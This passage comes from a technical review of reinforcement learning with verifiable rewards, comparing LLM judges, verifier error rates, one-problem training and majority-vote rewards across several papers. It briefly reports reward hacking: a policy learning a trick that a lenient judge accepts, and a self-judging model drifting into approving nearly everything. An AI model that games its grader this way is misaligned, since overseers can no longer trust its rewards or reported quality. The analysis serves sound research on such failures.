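|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 42.9 | 39.3 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B judge | 44.6 | 46.6 |

The judge added 1.8 points on the first set and 7.3 on the second. These averages leave out a fifth contest, HMMT 2024, because many of its scores are exact multiples of 1/30, which suggests that the models tried each of the 30 problems once, not the stated 16 times. With one attempt per problem, one more correct answer would raise the five-contest average by 0.7 points. Including HMMT 2024 doesn't change the pattern.

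### Easy formats and other ways around the problem

A team could avoid these difficulties by using only questions whose answers are easy to check. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by generating problems on the same topics with three answer formats. Training on problems with formula answers gave an average score of 31.8, compared with 31.2 for numerical answers and 25.2 for multiple choice, even though the multiple-choice set was the largest.

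Comparing multiple-choice letters is one of the most reliable ways to check an answer, but a correct letter is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a random guess among four to ten options is right 10% to 25% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the policy also learned to work backwards from the options, which doesn't help on questions without them.

Another approach is to build a verifier for the wider range of subjects. General-verifier and WebInstruct-Verified both come from General-Reasoner, a project that trained models on questions from many fields. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, General-Reasoner-7B averaged 20.8, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on mathematics from the same base model, averaged 23.8. This is only weak evidence against a verifier matched to the domain, because the models' training data and methods also differ. Huang and colleagues' 3.6-point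 gain on WebInstruct-Verified is better evidence, since only the verifier changed.

RLPR removes the separate verifier and rewards a response according to the probability that the policy itself gives to the reference answer. No judge has to determine whether two chemical names or two matrices are equivalent. But Dash and colleagues note that methods of this type still need a known correct answer, so a wrong reference answer would mislead the policy. Different ways of writing an answer may also remain a problem, because a policy that solves the plane puzzle and is about to write "0.5" might give a low probability to "1/2".

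### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

Huang and colleagues' experiments with hybrid verifiers show that a judge's accuracy can have little effect on the policy. Among the DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the plain 1.5B model accepted 50% of the correct ones with a precision of 0.70, while general-verifier accepted 80% with a precision of 0.90. But the two judges produced almost equally good policies, and the judge that the policy learned to exploit was a more accurate version of the plain model.

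Aggarwal and colleagues' judges for Qwen3-1.7B give a similar picture. They trained the policy on the problems that rules can't check, with and without showing the judge an answer key. These are the averages on the same four contests:

| Judge | Without answer key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.0 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B (same model as the policy) | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.7 | 45.6 |
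| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.3 | |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 45.9 | 46.6 |

A larger judge helped within the Qwen3 family, but size alone wasn't enough. The 8B Llama model did worse than the 1.7B Qwen model, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than Qwen3-32B.

Giving the verifier the answer key made surprisingly little difference to the quality of the trained policies. Qwen3-32B's verdicts were 16 percentage points more accurate with the key than without it, but the policies trained on them were equally good. After Qwen3-32B was trained as a judge, it was 92% accurate with the key and about 82% accurate without it, and the resulting policies differed by only 0.7 points.

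In Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, by contrast, judges with at most 81% accuracy lowered the policy's score, and those with at least 92% accuracy raised it. The trained judge without an answer key was roughly 82% accurate and raised the policy's score by 7.7 points. Any accuracy threshold must therefore depend on the task and the kind of error, or on how the researchers measured accuracy.

Part of the reason is that GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, while accuracy counts each verdict separately. Suppose the policy gets four of eight rollouts right on each of ten prompts. A strict judge rejects everything on two prompts and is otherwise correct. A lenient judge accepts one wrong answer on each of eight prompts, always because of the same trick, and is otherwise correct. Both make 8 mistakes in 80 verdicts, so both are 90% accurate. The strict judge's mistakes leave two prompts with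 no effect on training, and the other eight still give the correct update. The lenient judge's mistakes reinforce the trick on eight prompts, because each accepted wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B to judge answers by Llama-3.1-8B, by Qwen3-8B, or by the policy itself. Each copy became more accurate at judging the kind of answers it had trained on. But policies trained with the copies that had learned from other models' answers averaged 44.6, about a point lower than with the original Qwen3-32B.

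Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a judge should train on the policy's own answers. Such training raised their five-contest average by 1.5 points over the original judge, but nearly all of that gain comes from HMMT 2024, and the gain on the other four contests was 0.3 points. The evidence that training on the policy's own answers helps much is therefore weaker than the evidence that training on other answers can fail to help.

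### Low agreement, good training

Dash and colleagues also found judges that trained policies well even though their verdicts seemed poor. They asked each judge for a single yes or no on the whole response and compared its verdicts with those of the exact program. GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 55% of the correct responses and rejected 71% of the incorrect ones, so its J was 0.26. Yet the policy trained with it reached 85.6 on IFEval after 500 steps, slightly above the 85.0 reached when the judge used a checklist.

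They attribute this to the program checking a narrower standard than the judge. If the prompt asks for two science fiction books and a particular closing phrase, the program checks only for two items and the phrase. A judge may reject the response because it classifies one of the books as political fiction. That counts as a false negative, even if the judge's standard is reasonable and its rewards are useful. A low J can therefore mean that the judge and the auditor apply different standards to the task.

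The checklist did help the smaller judge, whose policy reached 84.2 with it and 80.8 without. Dash and colleagues explain such gains as a trade-off between noise and bias. If a judge's errors on K checklist items are independent, the variance of their average is at most

$$\frac{1}{4K}$$

while the variance of a single verdict can be as high as 1/4. The disadvantage is partial credit, because a response that misses one requirement of six still gets most of the reward.

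The error rates they measured allow a rough check of this trade-off. Take one response that meets all six requirements and another that misses one. The table gives the average reward for each, the typical noise in a reward (its standard deviation), and the difference between the average rewards divided by the noise:

| Judge and method | Reward, all six met | Reward, five met | Noise | Difference divided by noise | IFEval after training |
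|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, one verdict | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one verdict | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 85.0 |

The checklist brings the two rewards closer together but reduces the noise even more. This more than doubles the signal-to-noise ratio for the 20B judge. For the 120B judge, the ratio rises by only about a fifth, which is consistent with the checklist making little difference to the policy trained with that judge. The calculation assumes independent errors, and it doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B with one verdict trained a better policy than GPT-OSS-20B with a checklist, despite having a lower ratio.

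### Policies that judge themselves

Using the policy as its own judge avoids the need for a second model, but it has had mixed results. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-1.7B improved by 3.7 points when another copy of the model judged its answers without an answer key. Training that copy to judge the policy's answers didn't improve the results. Dash and colleagues found no gain from using the untrained policy to judge instruction following.

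Using the same parameters to write and judge responses is riskier. The reward rises whether the model writes better responses or becomes a more lenient judge, and the training algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. When Dash and colleagues trained a shared model without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. The model ended up approving nearly every item on the checklist, which they call "always-yes collapse".

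To remedy this, the model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where repeated votes gave a clear verdict. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed the checklist as a whole. With eight votes per item, the shared model gained 3.1 points in 100 steps, reaching 77.0. Training with a separate GPT-OSS-20B judge and the same kind of checklist gave a gain of 8.5 points after 200 steps. The safeguards also require trustworthy labels from a source other than the policy.

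## How much data is needed when the reward is reliable?

If the verifier is nearly exact and the model is already fairly good at the task, training on a few problems can improve the model almost as much as training on thousands. On tasks that the model mostly fails, a few problems help very little, but a large set can help a lot.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem about a sail. The wind's pressure on the sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, and the model has to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model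 usually got as far as the cube root, and it wrote 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

To fill a batch, Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times and sampled eight rollouts for each copy. They compared this with training on 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR, which included the sail problem. They also tried both sets with a verifier that accepted any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks:

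| Training problems | What the verifier accepted | MATH-500 | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1,209 problems | Answers that match the key | 73.6 | 35.9 |
| The sail problem | Answers that match the key | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems | Any readable answer | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| The sail problem | Any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |

Training on the sail problem alone gave 95% of the average gain from the full set. Adding a second problem brought the average to 36.6, about the same as the 36.7 from training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset.

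But a verifier that ignored correctness gave about 60% of the full set's gain. The untrained model often repeated itself at the end of a response and never reached a final answer, so learning to finish properly raised its score a lot. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.2 points with the full set and 5.8 with the sail problem. These additional gains are the more interesting part of the result because Qwen2.5-Math models can improve even with random rewards.

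A model can also learn from an example without training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt, along with a solution the model had written. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 22.4 to 37.4, compared with 40.2 after training on the problem. For the 1.5B model, the prompt gave less than half the gain from training.

Within 100 steps, the policy was solving the sail problem almost every time, yet its benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A group in which every rollout is correct has no effect on the policy, but if 99% of rollouts are correct, about 8% of groups of eight still contain a failure, or roughly ten groups in a batch of 128. Training also included a bonus for varied output, which leads the policy to try new approaches, some of them wrong. Without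 that bonus, the score improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus makes the policy explore while the reward keeps its new approaches correct.

After about 1,400 steps, the policy began mixing multilingual gibberish into its correct calculations for the sail problem, although its test responses stayed readable. By then it had generated about 1.4 million rollouts. Training on one problem saves the work of finding and labelling others, but not computing time.

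To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the policy on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each one varied between passes. The sail problem ranked first. The choice did not matter very much, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually, including some from the bottom of the ranking, raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. One had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard, so the policy almost never earned a reward from either.

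### Changing the key

Wang and colleagues also trained on the sail problem with different answer keys. The best MATH-500 score was 74.8 with the original key of 12.8, 73.4 with the more accurate 12.7, and 57.0 with the incorrect key of 4. A key that was a large number the model never guessed gave 64.4, about the same as the 63.4 from training with only the bonus for varied output. The untrained model sometimes answers 4, so the policy could learn to give that answer every time. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that wrong labels do more harm when the policy can produce them.

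Randomly changing 60% of the answer keys in the full set lowered the average over the six benchmarks only from 35.9 to 34.6. Changing 90%, which left about 120 of the 1,209 problems with correct keys, lowered the average to 31.2, worse than training on the sail problem alone.

### Other models and subjects

One problem was less effective for models that hadn't specialized in mathematics or that had already learned to reason at length. These are averages over the same six benchmarks:

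| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | | 19.8 |

The general Qwen2.5-1.5B model got 65% of the full gain from one problem and 95% from sixteen. The DeepSeek model got 59% and 90%. Its performance began to decline after about 100 steps when it trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer with four or sixteen. Llama's gains were too small to compare in this way. Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the test benchmarks, so differences of a point or so could easily be chance.

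Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tested whether training on a single mathematics problem also improves accuracy in other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 140 steps and averaged its accuracy over mathematics, several sciences, engineering and other fields. The average was 6.4% before training, 29.2% after training on one prealgebra problem, and 19.5% after training on the whole MATH set. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same after both kinds of training (38.0% and 37.2%), so the difference in the averages came from the other subjects.

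The model's starting scores are too low to reflect what it knew. It scored 5.1% in biology, where random guessing would do better because the questions come from multiple-choice tests. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from giving readable answers. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and found only marginal gains in science and programming, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. These results also suggest that training on mathematics adds little real ability in other subjects.

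Li and colleagues then had language models write problems that combine biology, chemistry and physics, and report that training on the best of these worked better than training on single problems from existing datasets. The best problem asks how many photons of 400-nanometre light carry enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The answer key gives 2, which appears to be wrong. With the constants in the question, breaking the 30 bonds takes 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and two photons carry only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the answer should be 3. As with the sail problem, a response can match the key through sound reasoning and slightly loose rounding, which may be why the error did no obvious harm.

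### Tasks that the model can't already do

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that training on one example works only if the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on mathematics problems or logic puzzles. For each subject, they compared the full training set with one problem that they selected by Wang and colleagues' method:

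| Test | Before training | One problem | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| KOR-Bench, operations | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| KOR-Bench, counterfactuals | 17.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| KOR-Bench, logic | 8.0 | 8.0 | 46.4 |
| SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |

By their measure, the model was well suited to the first three tests and poorly suited to the last two. The table supports a weaker version of their argument, because training on the full set gave better results than training on one problem on every test. The gap was 41 points on the counterfactual questions, so one problem was far from enough there, even though the model was supposedly well suited to the task.

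On SynLogic, a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle, training on a single problem produced no improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast, staying at 0.8 with one puzzle and rising to 21.0 with the full set. These comparisons are a little unfair to one-problem training, because neither model ever solved the selected puzzle at the start, so they had nothing to learn from.

Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, one that Qwen solved in 5 of 16 attempts and one that it solved in 1 of 16. Qwen quickly learned both and got better at other puzzles of the same kind, but it didn't improve on other kinds. This is a good reason to collect more problems, because if practice on one kind doesn't help with others, a training set presumably needs examples of every kind, however accurate the verifier is.

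### Repeating old problems

Showing the policy each problem more often can help make up for having fewer problems. Tan and colleagues tested the limits of this by fixing the total number of times the policy saw a problem and varying how often each problem was repeated. If the total were 50,000, for example, a reuse factor of 25 would mean seeing 2,000 problems 25 times each. They found no significant loss of accuracy at reuse factors up to 25, but clear overfitting at 100.

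The figure of 25 is approximate. Results from repeated runs of their 7B models typically varied by about 1.5 points, so a small drop in performance could have gone undetected. The smaller sets also had the same mix of difficulties as the full one and covered only mathematics. Dropping problems at random from such a set removes few kinds of problem entirely, whereas a small sample from a more varied collection would leave out many.

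Overfitting at 100 repeats is hard to reconcile with the sail problem, on which the policy trained about 179,000 times before its output broke down. The measurements differ because Wang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint and Tan and colleagues reported the final result. Also, much of the gain from the sail problem came from learning to finish a response, which doesn't require many different problems.

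Tan and colleagues also fitted a formula for how accuracy improves with data. If L is the share of test problems that the policy fails and D is the amount of training data,

$$\log L = -k \log D + E$$

where E is a constant for each model and k measures how quickly the model learns. Larger models have a larger k, but the increase slows down beyond about 32 billion parameters. The fitted values for the untuned Qwen2.5 models imply that k is about 0.05 at 7 billion parameters and 0.12 at 72 billion. Ten times as much data would then reduce failures by about 11% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger one. Halving the larger model's failures would take nearly 400 times as much data, if the formula held that far.

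These figures don't isolate the value of new problems. D grew with every training step, so a policy that had seen more problems had also received more updates. Tan and colleagues show that their formulas for data and for computing power are equivalent, and their results on reuse suggest that most of the improvement came from the extra updates.

More rollouts per problem also helped for a given number of problems. Among 7B models trained with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts, the largest groups gave the best accuracy. When the models were compared at equal compute, small groups did better if compute was low and large groups did better if it was high.

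### Which problems are useful

The number of problems matters less if the policy always solves or always fails many of them, since it learns nothing from those groups. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a group of eight answers has a 99% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both correct and incorrect answers. The chance falls to 34% if the model is correct 5% or 95% of the time, and to 8% if it is correct 1% or 99% of the time. When Wu and colleagues trained on logic puzzles, some early batches contained no mixed groups. If a later batch had too few, they duplicated the mixed groups it had.

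In HybridResearcher, training on a curated subset gave a score of 27.2%, compared with 21.0% for the full pool of 21,000 prompts. A group of rollouts is informative when its rewards differ, and 71% of groups were informative with the subset, compared with 38% with the full pool. The same number of rollouts therefore produced nearly twice as many informative groups. Curation may also have removed prompts with faulty answer keys, so the gain may not be due to difficulty alone.

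LIMR, a subset of MATH, gave a similar result. It consists of 1,389 problems whose rewards rose during a trial run in much the same way as the average for the whole set. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on LIMR gave an average score of 25.0% across all subjects, compared with 19.5% for training on all of MATH. In mathematics alone, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, varied difficulty and quantity together. They wrote programs that generate counting, graph and spatial problems along with their answers, and sorted the problems by how many of ten language models could solve them. They then trained Qwen3-4B on easy problems only or on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard ones. The test problems covered all three levels:

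| Training problems | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On the counting task, training on 100 mixed problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which Bauer and colleagues describe as a fivefold gain in efficiency. That estimate is unreliable. With 200 easy problems, the policy scored only 4.2 points lower, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points because the test had 200 questions. The run with 100 easy problems scored badly because training became unstable halfway through, and nobody repeated it with another random seed. The paper also reports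 the score for 100 mixed problems inconsistently, as 50.0% in the text and 44.2% in the table.

The other two subjects give conflicting results. In spatial reasoning, training on 100 mixed problems gave a score 3.5 points higher than training on 500 easy ones, but on graphs the score was 7.4 points lower. The harder graphs were larger, and the policy often ran out of space before finishing its answer. It therefore rarely earned a reward from the hard problems, which made them less useful.

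The number of training steps was also the same for every set in a subject, so each problem in a set of 100 came up five times as often as each problem in a set of 500. In counting, 500 mixed problems gave a lower score than 100, but performance on the validation problems was still improving when the run ended, so longer training might have reversed the order. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to use limited compute than about how many problems a policy can learn from.

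A longer run should also benefit more from a large and varied set. As the policy improves, it almost always solves problems that it used to solve half the time, so they stop having much effect, while some that it never solved become useful. A small set that suits the policy at the start could therefore run out of useful problems later. It makes sense to choose new problems by the policy's current success rate, since those that it always solves or always fails would only use up rollouts.

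Training on the sail problem alone was nearly enough because the model already had most of the ability it needed. For the same reason, a verifier that accepted any readable answer gave more than half of the gain, so a more accurate verifier also had less to add. This result does not show that a team should stop collecting problems and spend the money on its verifier. On SynLogic, where the model lacked the ability, the full training set raised the score by about 40 points with no change in the verifier. A fair comparison would have to vary the verifier and the number of problems in the same experiment.

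## In experiments, can more data or sampling make up for a weak verifier?

Extra rollouts can make up for a verifier's random errors, but the number needed rises steeply with the error rate. There is less evidence on whether extra problems can do the same, because the closest experiments rarely vary both the verifier and the number of problems. When the policy's own majority answer is used in place of an answer key, longer training on a large set of problems eventually makes the policy worse.

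### More rollouts with a noisy checker

In the model by Rad and colleagues, random errors slow training without changing its outcome, so enough compute should close the gap between a noisy verifier and a perfect one. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and flipping the rewards of individual rollouts at random. They varied the FPR and FNR from 0 to 50% and sampled 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt, running each of the 108 combinations once per model. They conclude that extra compute can't close the gap and that reducing false negatives is a much better use of resources.

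The formula they fitted to their results is less discouraging. For the final accuracy y of the 1.5B model, with x for the FPR, p for the FNR and r for the number of rollouts, it is

$$y = 0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p - 0.936x^2 - 1.052p^2 - 1.978xp + 0.0344\log_2 r$$

Each doubling of the rollouts adds 3.4 points, or 6.2 in the corresponding formula for the 0.5B model. The table uses both formulas to work out how many times as many rollouts would offset equal rates of false positives and false negatives:

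| FPR and FNR, each | 1.5B, change in points | 1.5B, rollouts to offset it | 0.5B, change in points | 0.5B, rollouts to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.5 | | −1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 20% | +7.0 | | −7.2 | 2.2 times |
| 30% | −1.4 | 1.3 times | −16.6 | 6.4 times |
| 40% | −17.8 | 36 times | −29.9 | 28 times |

For the 1.5B model, a third more rollouts would make up for 30% errors in each direction, but 40% errors would require doubling the number of rollouts about five times. At that error rate, a run with 8 rollouts per prompt would need nearly 300, far more than anyone tested. For the 0.5B model, the multipliers are close to the theoretical 1/J² (1.6, 2.8, 6.3 and 25), though the agreement may be partly luck.

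The gains at 10% and 20% are probably not real. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe accuracy as falling when the error rates rise. When both error rates are near 50%, the verdicts carry almost no information and accuracy drops sharply. A quadratic curve fitted to this drop will tend to bulge upwards at lower error rates, which would explain the gains. The bulge would also make the formula underestimate the loss at 30%, so 1.4 points is probably too low.

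The formula also can't show whether the gap narrows as rollouts increase. It adds the effect of rollouts to the effect of errors, so it gives the same difference between a clean and a noisy run at 8 rollouts as at 32. An appendix to the paper extends the range to 4–64 rollouts, with equal rates for the two kinds of error. For the 1.5B model, 64 rollouts with 30% errors gave better accuracy than 4 rollouts with none. For the 0.5B model, the same was true even with 40% errors. The 1.5B model's accuracy also levelled off when it had many rollouts and few errors, which suggests that noisy runs can catch up somewhat.

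According to the appendix, extra compute eventually compensates for the errors in many cases. This seems to conflict with the paper's main conclusion, but both can be true if they are based on different comparisons. A noisy verifier with 16 times as many rollouts can match a clean one with very few, but the clean verifier is still better when both use the same number.

The experiment doesn't refute the theory about the end point either. Each run made a single pass through the problems, and training included a KL penalty. In Rad and colleagues' equations, that penalty lowers the end point when the verifier is noisy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues say that at high error rates the policy took many more steps to reach its final accuracy, but they didn't study how extra steps trade off against errors. They also drew a new error for each rollout, whereas a real checker tends to repeat its errors.

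Their advice to reduce false negatives first has weak support. They base it on the best point on the fitted surface for the 1.5B model, which has an FPR of 30% and no false negatives, and which they take to mean that false negatives always hurt. But when the FPR is zero, the same formula predicts that accuracy rises until the FNR reaches 27% and is still higher at an FNR of 50% than with no verifier errors. False negatives hurt at the best point only because 30% of wrong answers already pass there.

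When the verifier makes only one kind of error, at a rate of 30%, the 1.5B model gains 8.5 points from false positives and 7.8 from false negatives, but this difference means little with one run per setting. The order is reversed for the 0.5B model, which loses 6.1 points from false positives and 2.1 from false negatives. Rad and colleagues' equation would predict roughly this, because false positives do more harm when a policy is usually wrong. The fitted formulas put accuracy after clean training at 40% to 53% for the smaller model and 61% to 68% for the larger one.

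### A larger set with unchecked answers

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepVision-103K*, compared a larger set of problems with a smaller one that had been checked. They collected school mathematics problems with images and kept about 99,000 that the model MiMo-VL-7B-SFT solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Gemini 3 Flash then checked whether each problem was complete, matched its image and had a correct answer, and about 22,000 failed. The dataset combines the remaining 77,000 with 26,000 visual puzzles.

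To find out whether the check was worthwhile, they trained a version of the same MiMo model on the verified set and on a larger set that kept the 22,000 rejected problems. They also tried the verified mathematics problems without the puzzles. These are average scores on four mathematics tests and three general ones:

| Training set | Steps | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.63 | 64.83 |
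| 103,000, verified | 200 | 70.10 | 70.92 |
| 125,000, unverified | 200 | 67.93 | 69.61 |
| 77,000, verified, no puzzles | 150 | 68.68 | 70.21 |
| 77,000, verified, no puzzles | 200 | 69.02 | 70.27 |

The larger set gave about 60% of the verified set's gain in mathematics and 78% in the general tests. But 200 steps probably weren't enough to use the extra data, so this result isn't clear evidence that quality matters more than quantity. Under the listed settings, each step draws 512 problems and trains on 256. If the comparison used these settings and drew one batch per step, each run drew 102,400 problems and trained on 51,200. That is about one pass through the verified set and 82% of the larger one.

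Both policies therefore trained on the same number of problems, with rejected problems replacing sound ones. Like Zhu and Kang's test with 600 database questions, this experiment measures the harm from bad examples when the number of examples is fixed. A run long enough to use all 125,000 problems might have narrowed or widened the gap.

The rejected problems seem to have harmed training as well as wasting steps. About 84,000 of the 102,400 problems in the unverified run would have passed the check. The 150-step run on verified mathematics drew only 76,800 problems and no puzzles, yet it scored 0.75 points higher in mathematics and 0.6 points higher in the general tests. These differences could be chance, since the number of test questions alone gives the mathematics average a standard error of about 0.8 points. Their direction is what one would expect, though, because the difficulty filter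 had already removed every problem whose key the model never matched in eight attempts. Any wrong key that remained was one the model sometimes agreed with, and Yang and colleagues found that such "active" labels do more damage.

More training on the same problems helped less than better answers did. Going from 150 to 200 steps on the 77,000 problems, which began a second pass through them, took about 25 hours on 32 GPUs and raised the mathematics average by 0.3 points. (Sun and colleagues write that it improved every benchmark, but two of the seven scores fell.) Removing the suspect problems raised the average by 2.2 points. Gemini's check wasn't free, and it may have discarded some hard problems whose answers were correct.

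### Why some models cope better

The effect of scarce or faulty data depends heavily on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles with few problems, with wrong labels, and with rewards that need no answer key. For each model, they used only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

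In the test of small sets, every run had 496 updates with 64 prompts each, so a policy trained on only eight problems saw each one about 4,000 times. On eight mathematics problems, the training reward of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose for about 300 steps, and its MATH-500 score had risen 29.7 points by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its highest reward after about 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. On mathematics and science tests in the same subject as their training problems, the Qwen models did about as well with 8 problems as with 2,048. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve much on new ones. Qwen also benefited from more data on the graph puzzles, which resemble little in its pretraining.

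To test the effect of wrong labels, Rahman and colleagues used 2,048 problems and replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With 30% of the labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as they did with correct labels. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama did noticeably worse in those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles.

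So the models that needed more problems also tolerated fewer wrong labels, which makes it harder to make up for wrong labels by adding problems. Qwen's tolerance also calls for some caution, since Qwen2.5-Math models can improve on MATH-500 with random rewards. Zhu and Kang found that the performance of one of these models fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, and a drop of a few points is easy to overlook in a plot of training curves.

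Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety wasn't its problem. But in mathematics, a language model judged that the reasoning in Llama's correct responses supported the final answer much less often than the reasoning in Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama was memorizing answers.

They then tried to give Llama-3.2-3B what it lacked. One treatment was further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The other was fine-tuning on solutions to 43,500 problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final solution. After each combination, they ran reinforcement learning with three kinds of weak supervision:

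| Preparation | 8 problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |
| Full reasoning only | Modest gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| Pretraining and final solutions | No real gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
| Final solutions only | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |
| Standard Instruct model | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |

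The first row is good evidence that earlier training decides whether a model copes, since all the models in the table have the same architecture. (The last row seems hard to reconcile with the 10.8 points that the Instruct model gained from eight problems in the earlier test, which used a shorter response limit.) But Rahman and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning data, keeping only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Training on eight problems or mostly wrong labels therefore worked only after the model had learned from tens of thousands of checked solutions, so data and a reliable verifier were still needed, but at an earlier stage of training.

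None of the studies discussed here tests each of several levels of verifier accuracy with each of several numbers of distinct problems. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of problems when all labels were correct and the share of wrong labels when there were 2,048 problems, so their results don't show whether 2,000 noisy problems are worth as much as 500 clean ones. Yang and colleagues came fairly close, testing five levels of wrong labels at 800 problems and one of those levels again at 4,000. Wang and colleagues tested two checkers, each with one problem and with 1,209, but one of the checkers ignored correctness.

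### Majority votes as rewards

A policy can also train without an answer key. TTRL, for example, rewards agreement with the policy's own majority answer, so it can be used even on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The test has only 30 problems, and the model may have seen some of them before.

At the start of TTRL training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority label is wrong, most wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly get no reward. But rewards can be mostly correct and still favor wrong answers. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a hard problem. Ten give the same wrong answer, three are correct, and the other 87 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer shared by the ten, and 87% of the rewards are right. But every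 accepted response is wrong and every correct one is rejected, so J is −0.10 for this problem.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where such training leads. Let m be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty. If the label stayed fixed and the policy trained until it reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability m′ would satisfy

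$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

A real update goes only part of the way, but every update raises the probability of the majority answer. If the majority answer stays the same, m approaches 1, and the policy ends up always giving the answer it gave most often at the start. If the policy starts out getting a problem right 40% of the time, with no wrong answer above 20%, its accuracy on that problem rises to 100%. If it starts at 30%, with one wrong answer at 50%, its accuracy falls to zero. More rollouts only identify the policy's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

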